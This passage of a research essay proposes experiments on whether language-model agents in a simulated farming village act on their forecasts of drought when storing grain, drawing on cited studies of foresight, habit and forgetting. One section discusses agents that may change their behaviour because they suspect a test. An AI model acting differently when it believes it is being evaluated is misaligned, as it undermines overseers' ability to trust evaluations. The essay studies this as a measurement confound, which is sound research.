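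Okcu and colleagues also found that text changed the agent's choice much more easily than editing its activations. When they added a sentence saying that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent switched in 62.5% of cases even when it had been at least 95% sure of its eventual move. A neutral sentence changed 9.6% of choices. Adding an activation vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random vector. In the village, editing the agent's notes is therefore a more promising way to test whether a forecast affects saving than editing its activations.

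The researcher could also have software carry out the last step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a model can write a correct algorithm and fail to follow it, and that an external program can run the algorithm instead. The village agent would state a forecast and a rule for how much to store given any forecast, and the software would apply the rule. If this agent prepared well while an ordinary copy with the same forecasts didn't, the ordinary copy failed to turn its forecasts into the right actions.

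### Agents that can look ahead

An agent might fail to prepare because it never considers what a shock would do. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents a simulator in which they could try an action before taking it. They tested nine vision-language models on four interactive tasks, including Sokoban and household navigation. In these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. The table shows five of the nine models.

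| Model | Episodes in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Some agents seldom used the simulator, but others used it in nearly every episode and did worse. Success rates fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models. The usage rates are consistent with 684 episodes per model. With that many episodes, chance could plausibly explain a fall of 4 points but is unlikely to explain one of 8. On questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator, GPT-5 never used it, and average accuracy barely changed for any model.

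Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15% of the simulated outcomes. They had GPT-4o label the reasons for success and failure. Common failures included repeating the same actions and planning endlessly without making progress. Agents also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it instead of comparing several options.

Requiring agents to simulate before they acted lowered average success on every task. The step limit could be part of the reason, because in the algorithm printed in the paper, each simulated step counts toward the episode's limit and leaves fewer steps for real moves. The agents were also predicting the consequences of their own moves, not events outside their control.

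A village simulator would let the agent play through the coming season with and without a drought. If the agent forecasts a 20% chance of drought, sees the simulated village go hungry and still stores nothing, it hasn't simply overlooked the consequences.

### Forecasts that fade during a long run

A language model retains only the text that the software passes from one call to the next. An agent may notice a risk in season three, leave it out of its notes and have no trace of it by season thirty. There is little evidence for this explanation. GPT-5.4 dropped its early concern about cash in EnterpriseArena, but only after a reassuring projection, so the projection may explain the change better than lost notes do. In the trust game of Mannekote and colleagues, the forecasts that worsened over time were about the model's own moves, not external shocks.

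To test for forgetting, the researcher would restore the agent's season-three forecast to the notes of some copies and add an equally long, irrelevant note to others. The software should show both groups only the most recent harvests, because they could work out the risk again from the full log. If only the first group stores more grain, the agent had stopped using the forecast in its decisions.

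### Preferences, habits and suspicion of a test

An agent with an empty store may have made a reasonable choice. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that asks a patient too few follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may place a high weight on not burdening the patient, and the two problems need different remedies. Similarly, Smolin and Wilder note that a model that requires a higher probability before accepting a bet could be risk averse rather than inconsistent.

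In the village, a risk-neutral, slightly impatient agent will store nothing at any hazard considered here. Its insurance choices would still reveal what it expects, because it would buy no cover at prices above the probability it assigns to drought and as much as possible at prices below it. If the price at which it switches matches its forecast, its preferences explain the empty store.

An agent may keep a full store out of habit. Schmied and colleagues showed models a history of random button presses in which one button kept recurring. The smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its payoff. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. For histories with up to ten repetitions, reinforcement learning cut the small model's rate from 70% to 35%. A village agent whose record shows that it stored 10 units in each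 of the last twenty seasons might likewise store 10 again only because of that record. To test this, the researcher can give copies of the agent the same harvests but change the record of past storage to 5 or 25 units. If the next decision follows the altered record, the agent is largely repeating its past choices.

The agent may also expect a shock because it suspects a test. Stories that introduce a granary usually go on to a famine, and a model that has read many of them, or many descriptions of experiments, may infer that the designer has planned a drought. None of the studies discussed here tests whether this happens with shocks. The unprompted worries about health and scams in Hao and Xie's saving problem could be ordinary caution rather than suspicion of a test.

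A realistic expectation about farming should depend on the harvests, not on whether the text looks like an experiment. The researcher could give all copies the same harvest log, but describe it to some as the records of a working farm and to others as a resource-management exercise. If the forecast is 5% for the farm and 20% for the exercise, the agent is responding to signs of a test. Asking copies what they think the exercise is for would help, but the question may suggest a hidden purpose.

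### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal, and all its results are invented to show how a researcher would interpret them. The agent is an open-weight language model, so researchers can record its activations as well as its answers. Each world contains one village and runs for 40 seasons. The software randomly assigns each world a constant drought hazard of 0%, 5%, 20% or 50%, with 60 worlds at each level and 240 in total. The agent sees the harvests but not the hazard.

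The agent's forecasts should match its evidence, which differs from the true hazard. About 13% of villages with a 5% hazard will have no drought in 40 seasons, so their logs will look like those from villages where drought is impossible. The table shows what an agent should expect under Laplace's rule after a typical run, and how much grain it should then store. The amounts assume that the last harvest was normal, the store is empty and only one season remains.

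| Hazard | Typical number of droughts | Reasonable forecast | Units stored, logarithmic utility | Units stored, relative risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2% | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 2 | 7% | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| 20% | 8 | 21% | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| 50% | 20 | 50% | 29.0 | 31.8 |

An agent can't rule out drought after forty normal harvests, so a few units of stored grain in a village with no hazard are not a sign of habit. The researcher could separate learning from acting by running further worlds in which the instructions state the hazard.

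After season 40, the software saves the state of each village that allows questions and makes several groups of copies. One group gives the probability of drought in the next season. Another starts with an empty store and a normal harvest, learns that the next season is the last, and decides how much to store. Each copy in a third group is offered insurance at a different price. The original agent's storage over the 40 seasons shows how it behaves when the researcher hasn't arranged the decision.

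The probe reads the activations of the copies that make the storage decision, just before they choose an amount. The researcher fits it on about 200 separate worlds with hazards between 0% and 60%, so it can't succeed just by recognising the four hazards in the main experiment. The researcher also runs the usual probe controls. Because the log is part of the prompt, the probe can hardly forecast better than a simple count of past droughts, but it can show whether the network holds this information in a readable form when it decides how much to store.

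Asking an agent questions may change what it does. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) cites earlier work in which telling models to estimate expected payoffs before choosing nearly eliminated a bias in their choices. The proposed experiment therefore divides the worlds at each hazard into three equal groups. In the first, the agent gives a forecast every season and keeps its answer in view. In the second, only copies of the agent answer questions, both during the run and at the end. In the third, no one questions the agent or any copy.

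Each group has 80 worlds across the four hazards. If average storage varies between worlds at the same hazard with a standard deviation of 10 units, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 1.6 units. The experiment could then detect whether questioning changes storage by 3 or 4 units. If agents whose copies answered questions stored a different amount from unquestioned agents, that would suggest that the copying had leaked information into the original run.

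The researcher should write down the predictions before running any of this. Goel and colleagues wrote down one of their predictions in advance. They expected a probe signal lasting several steps to predict failure better than a brief peak, and they reported that this was wrong.

### Interpreting the results

Suppose the forecasts average 3%, 7%, 20% and 48% at the four hazards, the probe separates the four kinds of village, and every agent stores 10 units. The agents have the information and can report it, but it doesn't affect how much they store. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain this, because a risk-averse agent should store more as the risk rises. If the agents buy full insurance at prices close to their forecasts, they can act on the risk and the problem is specific to storage. If they ignore the price of insurance too, their forecasts seem to have little connection with their decisions.

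Suppose the agents store 22 units even where the hazard is zero. With logarithmic utility, that implies a drought probability of about 30%. If the forecasts in these villages are near 3%, habit or a liking for grain is a more likely reason for the storage than fear of drought, and altering the record of past storage would help tell habit from a liking for grain. If the forecasts are also near 30%, the agents expect droughts despite 40 normal harvests. The researcher would then compare the farm and exercise versions of the log to see whether the agents suspect a test.

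Storage might instead rise with the hazard while every forecast stays at 20%. If the probe also separates the villages, the stated forecast is probably a stock reply that leaves out information the agent uses when it decides how much to store. An observer relying only on forecasts would wrongly conclude that the agent had learned nothing.

The opposite result, in which only the forecasts follow the hazard, can arise because a copy asked about drought can count the droughts in the log, while an agent deciding how much to store may never do so. If so, agents that give a forecast every season should store amounts closer to those in the table than agents that are never asked for one. A failed probe is weak evidence by itself, since the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or used too few worlds.

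If all three measures rise with the hazard, the agent very probably has an expectation that guides its saving, though the measures may still differ in level. For example, an agent might forecast a 7% risk and store 13.8 units. That much saving implies an expected risk of 14% if the researcher assumes logarithmic utility, but 7% if the researcher assumes a relative risk aversion of 2. If the agent fully insures at a price of about 7%, that would support the second assumption. If it fully insures at about 14%, that would suggest that its forecast is too low.

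### Whether an existing platform could run it

Akkil and colleagues' platform, Emergence World, can already stage shocks and has many of the other necessary parts. Its world has more than 40 locations, and its agents use over 120 tools and keep separate memories for events, reflections and relationships. Their energy and resources decay over time, and an agent that doesn't maintain them loses capabilities, so reserves matter. The software records every action, memory entry and vote, which would help show when an agent stopped considering a risk.

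Akkil and colleagues ran five worlds in parallel for 15 days, with the same roles and starting conditions. Four worlds each used a single language model, and the fifth used a mixture. The results ranged from stable self-government to the collapse of the whole population. Because there was only one world per condition, we can't tell how much of this variation came from the models and how much from chance. An experiment on shocks would therefore need many repeated worlds at each hazard.

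The platform's shocks would also have to occur at a fixed rate and leave a record that agents can learn from. Researchers would need a way to copy a whole world in the middle of a run, including every agent's memories. The platform accepts any language model with a compatible interface, so they could connect an open-weight model on their own servers and save its activations there.

Saving is harder to interpret in Emergence World because agents can vote to redistribute resources. An agent may keep a small reserve because it expects help, or because it fears that others will take what it stores. The platform also follows real time in New York, so 40 seasons would take 40 days at one season a day, and the proposal needs 240 worlds plus those for training the probe. A small purpose-built village could run much faster, and researchers could then use Emergence World to test whether the village's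 main result holds in a richer society.
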